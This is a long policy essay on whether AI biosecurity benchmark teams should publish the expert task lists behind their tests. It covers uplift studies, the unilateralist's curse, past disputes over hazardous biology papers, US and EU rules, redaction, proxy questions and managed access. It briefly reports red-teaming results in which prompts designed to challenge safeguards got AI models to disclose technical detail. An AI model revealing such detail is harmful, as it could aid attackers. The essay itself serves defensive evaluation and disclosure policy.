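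None of this work measures the effect of a task list, which would save an attacker the work of deciding what needs doing. OpenAI gave both of its groups the same five tasks, Hong and colleagues gave both of theirs the same laboratory objectives, and Zhang and colleagues set the same kinds of problems with and without models. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also gave its participants a procedure and varied only their access to ChatGPT. Because the researchers had already decided what needed doing in every case, the studies show what a model adds once somebody knows what to ask for.

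Researchers could use a harmless project to test safely how much an ordered task list helps novices plan. They might ask two groups of novices to plan a bakery, give only one group an expert's ordered list, and compare the plans. The result would not transfer neatly to weapons, but it would at least measure the effect of having a list.

### Four objections to restricting the list

The most common objection is that every item on the list is already public. OpenAI's study gives this some support, because participants found public information more easily than the company had expected. But the list also supplies the selection and order of the items, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving information already put together and searching for the pieces.

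One result in the study by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Models helped participants on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, all participants received the key published paper at the start, and those with models did no better than those without, scoring 0.534 against 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, directing people to the right source replaced much of the help a model would otherwise have given, and a task list gives people similar direction. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

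A more serious objection is that the main obstacle is practical skill. More than 90% of both groups in the laboratory trial failed to complete the core sequence, even with equipment and materials provided. This lowers the risk from a published list, perhaps by a great deal, but the result mostly concerns beginners. Thousands of people already have laboratory training. One of them could use a list to identify what lies outside their speciality, and a group could use it to work out whom to recruit. Some of the obstacles are also a matter of planning. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Transformer reports that the toll could have been far higher, and an expert it interviewed attributes the failure partly to poor planning of the release. With a break-even point as low as one in a million, an obstacle that stops nearly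 everybody may not reduce the risk enough.

There is still reason to guard the list even though an AI model can now write something that looks like it. The model's version lacks the experts' judgement, and a novice has no way to tell whether it is right. Joe Torres, one of the researchers on the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the Scale AI study, novices with models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

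This reply will probably get weaker, because the evidence on errors comes from 2025 models and newer ones may make fewer. A team can check this by having current models draft a list under secure conditions and asking its experts to compare the draft with their own. If the two were nearly the same, the expert list would add little, so restricting it would achieve little. The team would have to guard the comparison as closely as the list, since it would identify both the model's mistakes and the corrections.

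Finally, announcing that a list exists may draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of public concern that backfired. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they considered such weapons useful, and American fear of bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. But in both cases the adversary learned that a whole class of weapon was worth pursuing. AI companies already say publicly that they test for this danger, so announcing one more list adds little. Hiding the list's existence would also keep readers from understanding where a benchmark's questions came from.

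The way a team announces the restriction can still reveal information. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the details of only some categories, and so showed readers which parts their reviewers considered more sensitive. A rule that withholds everything below a certain level reveals less, although it also withholds more harmless material. It helps to decide what to withhold before the first version appears, and to state the restriction in a dull sentence. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with their own findings. They acknowledged that the results might be an attention hazard, left out operational detail and published the totals, arguing that concealment would keep defenders from preparing.

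## Who decides on release

Ackerman and colleagues do not say who decided to withhold part of their outline. Five parties could decide whether to release a task list, usually in this order: the authors, an outside reviewer, the institution or funder, a journal, and a government. The government has the most legal power, but dozens of people may have read the list before officials hear of it, so restricting it at that stage tends to protect the least.

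### From the authors to the government

The authors can stop a release completely, because nobody else has the list until they share it. They also know it best, including which tasks are based on a real case and which on one expert's guess. But they are usually also the most eager to publish it.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The lead researcher fills in a short form with the project proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of the start, then repeats both before publication. Early review suits a task list because the experts' notes and drafts are hazardous long before the final version exists. The weak point is the opening question of whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. A researcher who answers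 no can skip the questions that follow, which leaves the managers who must agree with that answer little written information for judging it.

An outside reviewer can stop a release only if the team has agreed in advance to obey. In RAND's procedure, managers call in a board of internal and external experts when a hazard looks new, severe or hard to judge. The board may recommend full publication, publication without the methods, sharing with selected readers or, rarely, abandoning the research, but the managers decide. Reviewers bring a fresh perspective, though they may have only days to read work that took months. They also have a reason to be too cautious, because they will be blamed for approving a list that is used in an attack but not for blocking a harmless paper. A reviewer whom the team chose and paid may instead be inclined to approve release.

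The institution can refuse clearance, halt the work or discipline an employee who publishes anyway. Its managers understand the legal risks better than the biology, and they may confuse a danger to the public with a danger to the institution's reputation. They may also trust a scoring tool too much. Atanda and colleagues convert estimates of likelihood and impact into scores from 1 to 5 and look up the result in a five-by-five grid. They warn that such a grid treats chances as different as 0.01% and 1% alike. A one-in-a-million change, which was enough to decide the earlier break-even example, would get the same lowest score. For unlikely but grave events, they suggest calculating the expected harm directly.

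A funder has similar power through the terms of its grant, but much less after the last payment. AI developers back the fund that paid for the bacterial list. They want a benchmark they can use, but they may not want outsiders to run it on their models and publish embarrassing scores.

A journal can refuse to publish a manuscript, but it can't stop the paper from appearing elsewhere. In 2003, a group of leading journal editors agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. Editors can ask specialists to judge this, though doing so exposes the information to more people. Editors also compete to publish striking results. Many papers on AI evaluation never reach an editor, because their authors post them as preprints or on a company website. Some biology preprint servers check submissions for biosecurity risks, but the check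 is much quicker than peer review.

Governments may know from intelligence what particular groups are looking for. They can cut funding, refuse an export licence and classify some kinds of information. But officials often cannot explain a refusal without revealing what they know, which makes it hard for anyone to correct them. Consulting a government also creates another copy of the list. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even if officials share it only with people who need it.

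### The unilateralist's curse

A list can get out even if everyone who holds it means well. Suppose that ten people each have a copy, that any of them can publish it, and that publication would do more harm than good. Even after careful thought, each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes. That chance rises to 64% with 20 holders and 92% with 50.

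Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They show that when several altruistic agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the person who publishes a list is the one who judged the danger to be smallest.

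Ten holders is a realistic number, since ten experts compiled the bacterial list, fifteen people wrote queries for it, and every vetted user adds another holder. The 40% chance of release assumes that holders make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same hazard review, they will probably all make the same judgment, and the chance stays near 5%. The 40% figure also assumes that one person can release the list alone, which a team can make harder by giving each contributor only part of it.

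The unilateralist's curse can arise when deciders act one after another, unless each has a veto. Authors rejected by one journal can submit to another, so refusals by a hundred cautious journals give little protection if one more accepts the paper.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Schubert (2022) lists ways to do this: people who hold the information can adopt a procedure for deciding as a group, talk to each other before anyone acts, or make it a norm to defer to the others.

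How strict the group's rule should be depends on the risk of blocking a release that would have done good. Suppose each of the ten holders also has a 5% chance of making this opposite mistake.

| Rule for release | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may release | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least six of the ten must agree | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |
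| All ten must agree | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

Requiring everyone's consent moves the 40% to the other column. A majority vote looks nearly perfect only because the example again assumes independent mistakes. Ten biosecurity experts have read much the same literature and worry about much the same cases, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a real vote would do far worse than the middle row shows.

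Joint decisions are also slow, and they favour whatever most people already believe. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay attacking the principle, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects instead that people who allow for their own fallibility will act less often and so suffer less from the curse. Someone tempted to publish a list could start by asking why the nine other holders have not. If the others considered publishing and decided against it, that is evidence that publication is a bad idea.

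The historical objection is weaker for a task list than for most things, because the group can reverse a refusal but not a publication. A majority rule that lets applicants appeal therefore seems better than either extreme, provided the vote actually binds the holders.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known dispute over publishing hazardous biology began after nearly every early chance to prevent it had passed. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin led separate experiments on H5N1 bird flu with US government funding. Before anyone seriously discussed withholding the results, both teams had finished the work and sent manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*, and Fouchier had described his findings at a conference.

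In autumn 2011, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. The board has up to 25 voting members, drawn from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and it can only advise. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the rest would get it through a separate channel.

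No system existed for sharing the missing details with responsible scientists who asked for them, and the editors of *Science* said their decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan for one. Someone had to decide who would hold the full papers, who would judge requests, which countries' scientists would qualify and what would happen if a recipient passed the details on. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up and regulate such a system quickly enough, given the national and international complications. They recommended publishing the papers in full after a delay.

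American law also complicated restricted release. Export rules largely exempt published research, but the withheld details would not count as published, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. Freedom of information law made it difficult for a government office to promise to keep unclassified papers confidential.

The board met again at the end of March. It had revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits, but there was no workable channel for sharing the details only with vetted users. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the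 meeting to produce that outcome.

Both papers had appeared by the end of June, but the Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to the American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

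It is hard to say how much a lower estimate of the danger contributed to the board's change of advice. The board had lost its preferred option and had to choose between publishing everything and keeping the details from people who needed them. A team that promises its task list to vetted users could face the same choice if it has not worked out who will judge the requests. It should set up a process for handling them before it announces the restriction.

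A team today cannot count on the board for help with that. Atanda and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Snyder and others, write that the board's founders meant it to give technical help with difficult experiments, but that people rarely consulted it and it has not offered such help since the H5N1 dispute.

### The botulinum sequence

Two years later, a small number of people made a similar decision. Scientists at California's public health department consulted federal agencies before leaving the genetic sequence out of their 2013 papers on the botulinum toxin. They omitted it from the first version, so there was no public quarrel.

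The California team had also said that it would withhold the sequence only until a treatment was available, a condition that other scientists could check. Federal laboratories then found that an existing antitoxin worked, which removed the reason for secrecy. The sequence was public by 2015, after a year or two of restriction.

This case drew less controversy than the influenza dispute, but it was not clearly handled better, because the secrecy may have delayed the discovery that the toxin was treatable. A task-list team could likewise state in advance what would make it reconsider its decision, such as a finding that current models can produce an equally good list without help.

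### American research policy in December 2026

US policy on dual-use research has changed repeatedly since those disputes. In late March 2012, the government issued rules for research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that a review under those rules could lead officials to classify the research or end its funding. A broader policy followed in 2024 but was quickly rescinded, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025). An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments and called for a replacement policy.

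The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that could make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Applicants for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether their project fits the definition. Those who deliberately make a false statement can lose eligibility for up to five years. An independent board will review borderline proposals before an agency funds them.

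The new policy names information hazards among the serious consequences it considers, but its definition also requires research with a biological agent, so it would not cover a task list that experts write at a desk. Even purely computational work, including the design of new agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for an outright ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. The White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor developments.

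The policy's publication rules are mostly lenient. Authors must describe their precautions in their cover letter if a journal asks, and journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, adds in a summary with the same title as the policy that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

Under one firmer sentence, research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the security of life-science research. This could plausibly cover a task list at a university with federal life-science grants. The sentence gives no test for what compromises national security and names nobody to apply one, so in practice the university would have to decide for itself.

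The policy applies even less to a privately funded company. It encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that the government says it needs further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, and that officials are still exploring measures for privately funded work. Even a law that covered privately funded work would not cover a task list if it kept the same definition.

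Agencies have yet to fill in many of the details. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Research that NIH has already flagged stays on hold until that guidance exists. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. The U.S. government's guidance for the 2024 policy included a section on communicating findings responsibly. Similar guidance would help evaluation teams, even if it did not bind them.

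### Export controls, classification and the European code

The July policy leaves export controls in force, and they apply regardless of who paid for the research. American rules cover certain technical information about biological agents as well as physical goods. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A detailed task list with expert notes might be controlled, though a broad outline probably is not, so a team should get legal advice before sending a task list abroad.

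As in the influenza case, the rules generally do not apply to information that is available to everyone. A team that shares its list with one carefully chosen researcher in London may therefore need a licence, while a team that puts an ordinary research paper on the internet usually does not. Avoiding the paperwork would not justify publishing a list, but a restricted release needs legal as well as biological expertise.

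Classification applies to even fewer private teams. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. They could classify a list that a contractor wrote for a federal agency, which would restrict it to people with security clearance, but normally not one that a private team wrote for a private fund. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even when a private person works it out, but it has no equivalent rule for biology.

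In Europe, the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who accept its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets a fuller account than the public does.

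The code allows a developer to publish a task list but doesn't require it, since a public summary only has to describe the results at a high level. The code applies only to companies that sign it, so an outside evaluator is bound only by its contract with the company.

A list written at a desk by a privately funded team can thus fall outside the research policy, classification and the European code. Export controls may apply if the team sends the list abroad, and criminal law applies if it knowingly helps someone who plans an attack. Neither determines whether an honest team should publish, so the decision falls to the authors and anyone they have given a veto. Granting a veto is easiest before the experts start writing. A short agreement could name the people who vote on release, set the majority they need, and bind every contributor to the result. It could also settle who takes over if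 the team breaks up, since a list meant to stay valid for five years may outlast the project.

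## Choosing how much detail to print

The people who vote on release can publish a task list in full, withhold it, or choose something in between. They can print its size, its headings, a few blurred examples, a harmless substitute for its questions, or the questions themselves. The bakery example shows how these options differ, from the least revealing to the most.

| Level of detail | In the bakery | What a defender can do with it | What it may give away |
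|---|---|---|---|
| Method and counts | "Ten bakers listed about a hundred tasks." | Judge how much work went into the list | That the list exists and how long it is |
| Broad stages | "Premises, equipment, staff, customers" | See which part of the process a result refers to | Little, unless a heading is surprising |
| Sanitised examples | "Choose an appliance that suits the building." | See what kind of task the list contains | The pattern of a task, from which a skilled reader may guess others |
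| Proxy questions | "How much power does a pottery kiln draw?" | Test any model, without asking permission | Related knowledge, and a hint of what the team cares about |
| Full questions without answers | "How much power does a deck oven draw?" | Run the real test, with experts to mark it | The tasks behind the questions |
| Everything | The ordered list, with questions and answers | Repeat, check and extend all of the work | A plan |

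The order is approximate because a text can reveal more by being more specific or by being closer to the dangerous subject. The kiln question is specific but unrelated to bread, and the four headings describe the bakery only vaguely. Printing a thousand kiln questions could be safer than printing two carelessly chosen examples from the real list.

### Counts and broad stages

Readers can learn a fair amount about a test from its method and counts alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, whose release of 9 July 2026 includes 100 text-only questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Biosecurity experts selected the pathogens for their potential use in weapons, and subject specialists wrote and checked the questions. An official can learn from this description what a score on the test refers to, but nobody can tell from it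 whether the questions are good, so a team that prints only this much is asking readers to trust it.

Even task counts can reveal useful information. If a bakery's list has 40 tasks under "premises" and three under "staff", a newcomer learns where most of the work lies. A total for the whole list is safer to print than totals by category, and both are safer than a count of the tasks experts marked as essential.

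In its 2024 study, OpenAI withheld the tasks but named five broad stages and reported results for each. Readers could see, for instance, that students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks, which a single average would have hidden. Results by stage also show an attacker where a model helps most, so a team that publishes its stages should decide separately whether to publish the results for each one.

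Policymakers can use an outline that has no tests attached. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out two simplified pathways, one for a deliberate attack and one for a laboratory accident. It attaches policy options to each step, because policymakers need to understand the process before deciding where to intervene. The brief draws the steps in a straight line, a simplification that matters little for this purpose. An evaluator could not build a benchmark from the outline, which was written for policymakers.

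### Sanitised examples

An example shows readers how specific the entries are, which headings cannot do. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a benchmark published in July, measures how much sensitive detail models reveal. Its 480 prompts come from 24 scenarios, each framed in four ways, with five wordings of each framing. The paper prints one general description for each of six areas of biomedical risk and leaves out the names, procedures and quantities.

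Zhu and colleagues explain that some full scenario descriptions contain information that readers do not need in order to understand or reproduce the method. Other teams could check whether readers need each sentence they plan to print for either purpose. This is easier to judge than whether a sentence is dangerous, and it removes a good deal of material before anyone has to argue about danger.

Outsiders can use the sanitised version to examine the design and reuse the grading scale. They can also check that the statistics treat the 20 versions of each scenario as related, since 480 prompts from 24 scenarios are much weaker evidence than 480 unrelated prompts. They cannot judge whether the scenarios are realistic or rerun the whole test without the unredacted high-risk prompts, which Zhu and colleagues say they may provide through controlled access. Zhu and colleagues also write that anyone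 who wants the data must first agree to terms of responsible use. Perhaps the terms cover the public part and the controlled process covers the rest, but the paper does not connect the two statements.

### Proxy questions

A proxy question tests knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge but less harmful. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which is now mainly of historical interest. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained that AI companies kept their tests private, so other researchers could not study the risk or work on reducing it. But they also expected a public set of truly sensitive questions to help attackers, so they wrote multiple-choice questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge.

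A bakery could use the same approach to find out whether a trainee can copy its secret wedding cake. Without including the recipe, it could ask about whisking egg whites, which a baker has to learn first (a precursor), an ordinary birthday cake (a neighbour), or sugar flowers, one part of the wedding cake (a component).

Li and colleagues then filtered their questions. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against American export rules. The team removed 122 biology questions. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web page for the project, mentions the exclusion in one sentence that doesn't indicate what the missing questions were about.

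The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Defenders gained a lot from open publication. Anyone can install the test with a few commands from *WMDP* in the public collection Inspect Evals. Li and colleagues also used the questions to measure "unlearning", a way of removing chosen knowledge from a model.

The test has lost much of its value because capable models no longer get low scores, which were the informative ones. Li and colleagues pointed out that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four models on the 1,273 biology questions, where guessing would earn 25%.

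SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses milder questions and is shared only with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the test's troubleshooting questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. It counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images, so the Frontier Model Forum's count of 322 may refer to another version.

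Restricting questions can make sense even when they already leave out the worst material, because troubleshooting advice about a mild example can teach an attacker skills that carry over to more dangerous work. Restriction also helps keep the questions out of companies' training data, which matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill they test.

### Do proxies measure the right thing?

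Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, the third paper on the bacterial framework, object to testing models on harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. Many benchmark teams ask about milder pathogens instead of naming the ones that military programmes once developed. Models learn about the two groups from different texts. Less public information exists on laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with *E. coli*, but much more exists on its history as a weapon. A model might therefore know less or more about the dangerous bacterium than about the stand-in, and a team that tests only the stand-in cannot tell which.

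The kiln has the same weakness, because a model that has read thousands of posts by potters may answer questions about kilns well but do badly on deck ovens.

Li and colleagues have some evidence in favour of proxies. They used the 122 biology questions they had removed as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. Unlearning then reduced one model's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Scores on the private questions fell to a similar level.

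The fall after unlearning is stronger evidence than the original match. Two sets of questions can be equally difficult by coincidence, but if removing the knowledge behind one set also removes the answers to the other, both probably draw on much the same knowledge. However, the check covered only two fairly small models from several years ago, and the same project wrote both sets in the same multiple-choice format. It does not show that proxies work for the long, open-ended questions that Ackerman and colleagues use, some of which are not about biology. Unlearning also removed some introductory virology, so the proxies were close to ordinary science as well as to hazardous knowledge.

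Proxies are also poor at testing safeguards. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, one model refused 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and the other three refused none. A company that relied on those questions could measure its model's knowledge of biology, but not whether the model would refuse dangerous requests.

Evaluators could settle much of this dispute by asking the same questions twice under secure conditions, once about a stand-in and once about the pathogen it replaces. They could then publish the average difference in scores without printing the questions. Ackerman and colleagues already have much of the material because they ran their prompts through a model more than once with different bacteria.

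Until someone publishes such a comparison, the safest arrangement is probably to pair a public proxy set with a small private one, as Li and colleagues did. Outsiders could then work on the problem using the public set, while the team used the private set to check whether the public one still tracks the danger. The team would have to repeat the check as models change, and guard the private questions as closely as the task list.

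Writers also have to be careful when they justify their choice of proxies, because the explanation can reveal what the proxies stand for. A bakery that explains "we ask about kilns because they resemble deck ovens" has revealed that its real subject is deck ovens. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem. They wanted to show that their questions covered every stage of a biological threat, but acknowledged that an open benchmark could not list every area of concern. They withheld questions on one stage to limit the hazard, so their proxy covers that stage less fully.

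### Questions without answers

Ackerman and colleagues used their task list to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a dataset of 1,010 open-ended prompts with no answer key. It comes in three formats, two of which use placeholders.

| B3 format | Bacterium | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Prepopulated | Named | Named |
| Agent agnostic | Placeholder | Named |
| Agent and location agnostic | Placeholder | Placeholder |

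The placeholders let an evaluator choose which bacterium to test. Ackerman and colleagues do not present them as a way to hide information, and the placeholders would hide little. Someone who has already settled on a bacterium can fill in the blank in seconds, and a question that works for any bacterium may be more useful than one about a single species. The prepopulated format also reveals which bacterium the team used when checking whether each prompt could detect uplift.

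Ackerman and colleagues argue that including real high-risk pathogens is less hazardous because B3 does not supply the correct answers. They are right if the comparison is with a multiple-choice test, which narrows the possibilities to four even without a key. With a key, a novice does not have to judge which one is correct.

But readers can learn from the questions themselves. A newcomer who reads "How do I get the fire inspection done before the oven arrives?" learns that there is an inspection, that it involves the oven and that it should come first. B3 has nearly nine prompts per task on average, enough for a reader to work out most of the tasks.

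A reader can also put the questions to an AI model. Zhu and colleagues tested five current models with prompts designed to challenge their safeguards. The models gave relevant technical detail in 9% to 64% of cases and a complete procedure in less than 6%. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and their prompts covered subjects well beyond weapons, so the figures do not measure how well an attacker with B3 would do. They do suggest that leaving out the answers gives only partial protection, which will shrink as models improve unless safeguards improve too.

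In Bostrom's terms, a dataset without answers avoids a data hazard but still has most of the attention hazard. The claim by Ackerman and colleagues is therefore a fair reason to prefer B3 to a similar dataset with answers, but not a reason to publish B3.

A team that withholds answers should also withhold its scoring guide, because readers can work out the answers from it. For example, if a guide awards one mark for checking the wiring and another for measuring the doorway, readers learn that a correct answer includes both steps.

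Liu and colleagues published only part of ABC-Bench, SecureBio's benchmark of June 2026. It has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations, and the paper omits the prompt for one task. They acknowledge that publishing such tests creates an attention hazard, but judge that the benefits are greater because major AI companies already use the benchmark to test models before release. They also argue that the tasks measure abilities already documented in the public literature.

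This last argument applies to only part of the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues write that one task has no published protocol, and they omit that task's prompt. Their decision is more careful than the general reason they give for it. A reviewer should ask for a reason for each entry, because a statement that is true of most entries can hide the exception.

None of these teams has printed everything about a hazardous list. WMDP comes closest in form because it is completely open, but its team first removed the questions that worried them. Publishing a full task list with questions and answers would harm defenders even if no attacker ever read it, because developers might accidentally train their models on the questions, which would gradually spoil the test.

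### How redaction fails

Teams often prepare several documents from the same material and cut each one separately. Suppose three people edit a paper, a set of slides and a report to the funder, and each removes a fifth of the 117 tasks, or about 23. If they choose independently, only about five tasks are missing from both the paper and the slides, and about one from all three. Real editors would agree more often, because some tasks are obviously more dangerous than others. But they would disagree about borderline tasks, and a reader who collected all three documents would see most of them.

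Applying one list of exclusions to every document solves the problem as long as the team can keep to it, but journals may make that difficult. Batalis notes that journals' policies on dual-use information vary and can be vague, and that it is unclear whether some would accept a paper with redacted or incomplete information. A team that moves its paper to another journal may have to cut it again to meet a different standard, so it should ask about redaction before submitting.

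Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be informative together. A bakery's floor plan shows how much space the oven takes up, an electrician's invoice shows how much power it needs, and a flour order shows how much bread it bakes. A competitor with all three could probably identify the oven. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about models, which tend to release partial technical details that may become useful when combined with outside knowledge. The same is true of papers, so a reviewer has to consider what else is already public, including other teams' work.

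Numbering and labels can help readers infer what is missing. Each BioDisclose record has an identifier that shows its area, scenario, framing and wording, so users can keep related prompts together in statistical analysis. In an ordered task list, a similar identifier would show where each missing entry belongs. If entries 11 and 13 are about ovens, a reader can probably guess entry 12. Random identifiers avoid this. Labels need the same care, because a label that names the missing detail shows readers what to look for, while a yes-or-no mark reveals little.

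Finally, earlier copies persist after a revision. In April 2024, the WMDP team changed some questions, removed others and asked users to download the set again, according to a copy of the project's notes on ecosyste.ms. Anyone who missed that request may still have the old version. Two question totals also remain in circulation, 4,157 in a version of the preprint and 3,668 in the published paper.

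The old copies do no harm in this case, because the team removed cybersecurity questions for being too long and biology questions for having too little potential for misuse. If it had removed questions for being too dangerous, anyone with both versions could have compared them and found the ones that alarmed the experts. A correction after publication can create a stronger attention hazard than the original mistake. If a team must remove something, a routine update that changes many entries reveals less than one that only deletes three entries.

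### A checklist before publication

Someone who did not compile the list should review the final version of the paper together with its supplements, slides, code and data.

1. For each level of detail, name the readers who need it and what they would do with it. Cut anything that no legitimate reader needs in order to follow the method.
2. Mark every passage that goes beyond general concepts, such as a specific name, a quantity or an order of steps. Ask the authors to justify each one separately.
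3. Read only the questions, captions, labels and scoring rules, and try to reconstruct the tasks from them. If that works, handle this material as part of the task list.
4. Decide which part of each example is sensitive. In a test of safeguards, it may be the wording of the prompt and not the biology.
5. If the paper uses proxies, check that it does not explain what each one stands for, and that the team has compared them with a private set.
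6. Compare all the documents with one list of exclusions. Include earlier drafts, conference talks and anything already sent to a funder.
7. Look at the gaps. Numbering, headings and subtotals should not show what is missing or why it worried the team.
8. Make sure that the authors have deleted withheld text from the files, including comments and earlier revisions, and have not just covered it with a black box.
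9. Estimate how serious the harm could be, how soon it could happen, how easily someone could cause it and what defenders could do in response. Batalis draws these factors from the American government's 2024 guidance on communicating research.
10. Assume that nobody can recall the published version. If the reviewers still disagree about a passage, print the next less revealing version of it and state plainly that the team has withheld some detail.

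## Deciding who may see the list

A team that cuts passages from its paper should expect people to ask for them. Some requests will come from safety teams at AI companies, others from academics, students or officials, and perhaps a few from people who mention no employer. The team's decision should depend on what each person would do with the material. It can't observe that, so it has to guess from details such as a name, an employer and a list of publications.

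Managed access means releasing material under conditions that depend on who asks and how hazardous the material is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases the checks on a user on how risky the tool is and what kind of access the user would get. The same approach suits a task list. An applicant who wants a few withheld headings needs less checking than one who wants every task. Less checking is also needed for someone who will read the tasks in a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system from which nobody can take data, than for someone who will receive a file.

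### Six separate checks

Vetting can cover at least six checks. A team should record its answer to each one separately, because an impressive answer to one makes it easy to forget another. For example, a team vetting a famous professor may not think to ask why she needs the list.

| Check | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The applicant is who they claim to be | What they intend |
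| Institution | An employer knows them and can discipline them | Whether the employer supervises this particular work |
| Record | They have done related work that others can inspect | Whether they can keep a secret |
| Stated purpose | They can describe a project that would use the list | Whether they will keep to it |
| Need for this level of detail | A less revealing version would not do | Whether they are trustworthy |
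| Acceptance of conditions | They know the rules and the penalties | Whether they will obey them |

Checking what applicants need protects the list even if the team misjudges someone, because a person who receives only the headings cannot leak the tasks. A journalist writing about why new bakeries fail can work from the four headings in the bakery's outline, while a consultant looking for a forgotten permit has to see the tasks. It makes sense to ask about need first, because many applicants will be happy with a less revealing version, and the team then has no reason to investigate them.

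Conditions of access work least well against the most dangerous applicants, because someone planning a mass killing has little reason to fear a claim for breach of contract. A signed agreement does help prevent careless disclosure, such as forwarding the file to a colleague or quoting a task in a talk, and careless users are probably far more common than those planning an attack.

### The questions and the answers

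SecureBio's benchmark *BioTIER* (July 2026) shows why a team should decide separately who may see a set of questions and who may see a model's answers. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets, and SecureBio recommends a different rule for answering each.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test whether safeguards have worked |
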